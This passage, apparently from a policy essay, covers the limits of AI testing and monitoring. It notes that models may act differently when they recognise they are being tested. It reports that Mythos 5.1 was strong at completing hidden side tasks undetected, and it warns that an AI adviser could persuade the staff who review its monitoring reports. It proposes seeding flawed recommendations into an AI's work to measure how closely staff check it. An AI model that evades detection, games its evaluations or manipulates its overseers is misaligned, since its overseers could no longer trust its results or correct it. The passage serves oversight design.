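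A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found no sign in its monitoring that Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A clean test result provides less assurance as models get better at avoiding detection.

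The hardest dangers to catch are those that appear only after people can no longer respond. OpenAI prefers to monitor after release, which suits propaganda campaigns because the accounts can be banned and the harm is usually reversible. This approach is much less suited to an AI that acts as a trusted adviser. An official who slowly comes to depend on an assistant breaks no terms of use, and if the people reading the monitoring reports have themselves been persuaded, they may see nothing wrong.

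Organisations can deal with this by measuring their own vulnerability before harm occurs. For example, a ministry could slip 20 deliberately flawed recommendations a month into the work its AI prepares, and go back to human drafting if staff approve more than two. The ministry would learn whether its staff were still checking the AI's work while it still had people who could do that work themselves. It could do this without knowing whether the AI was misaligned or how persuasive it was.
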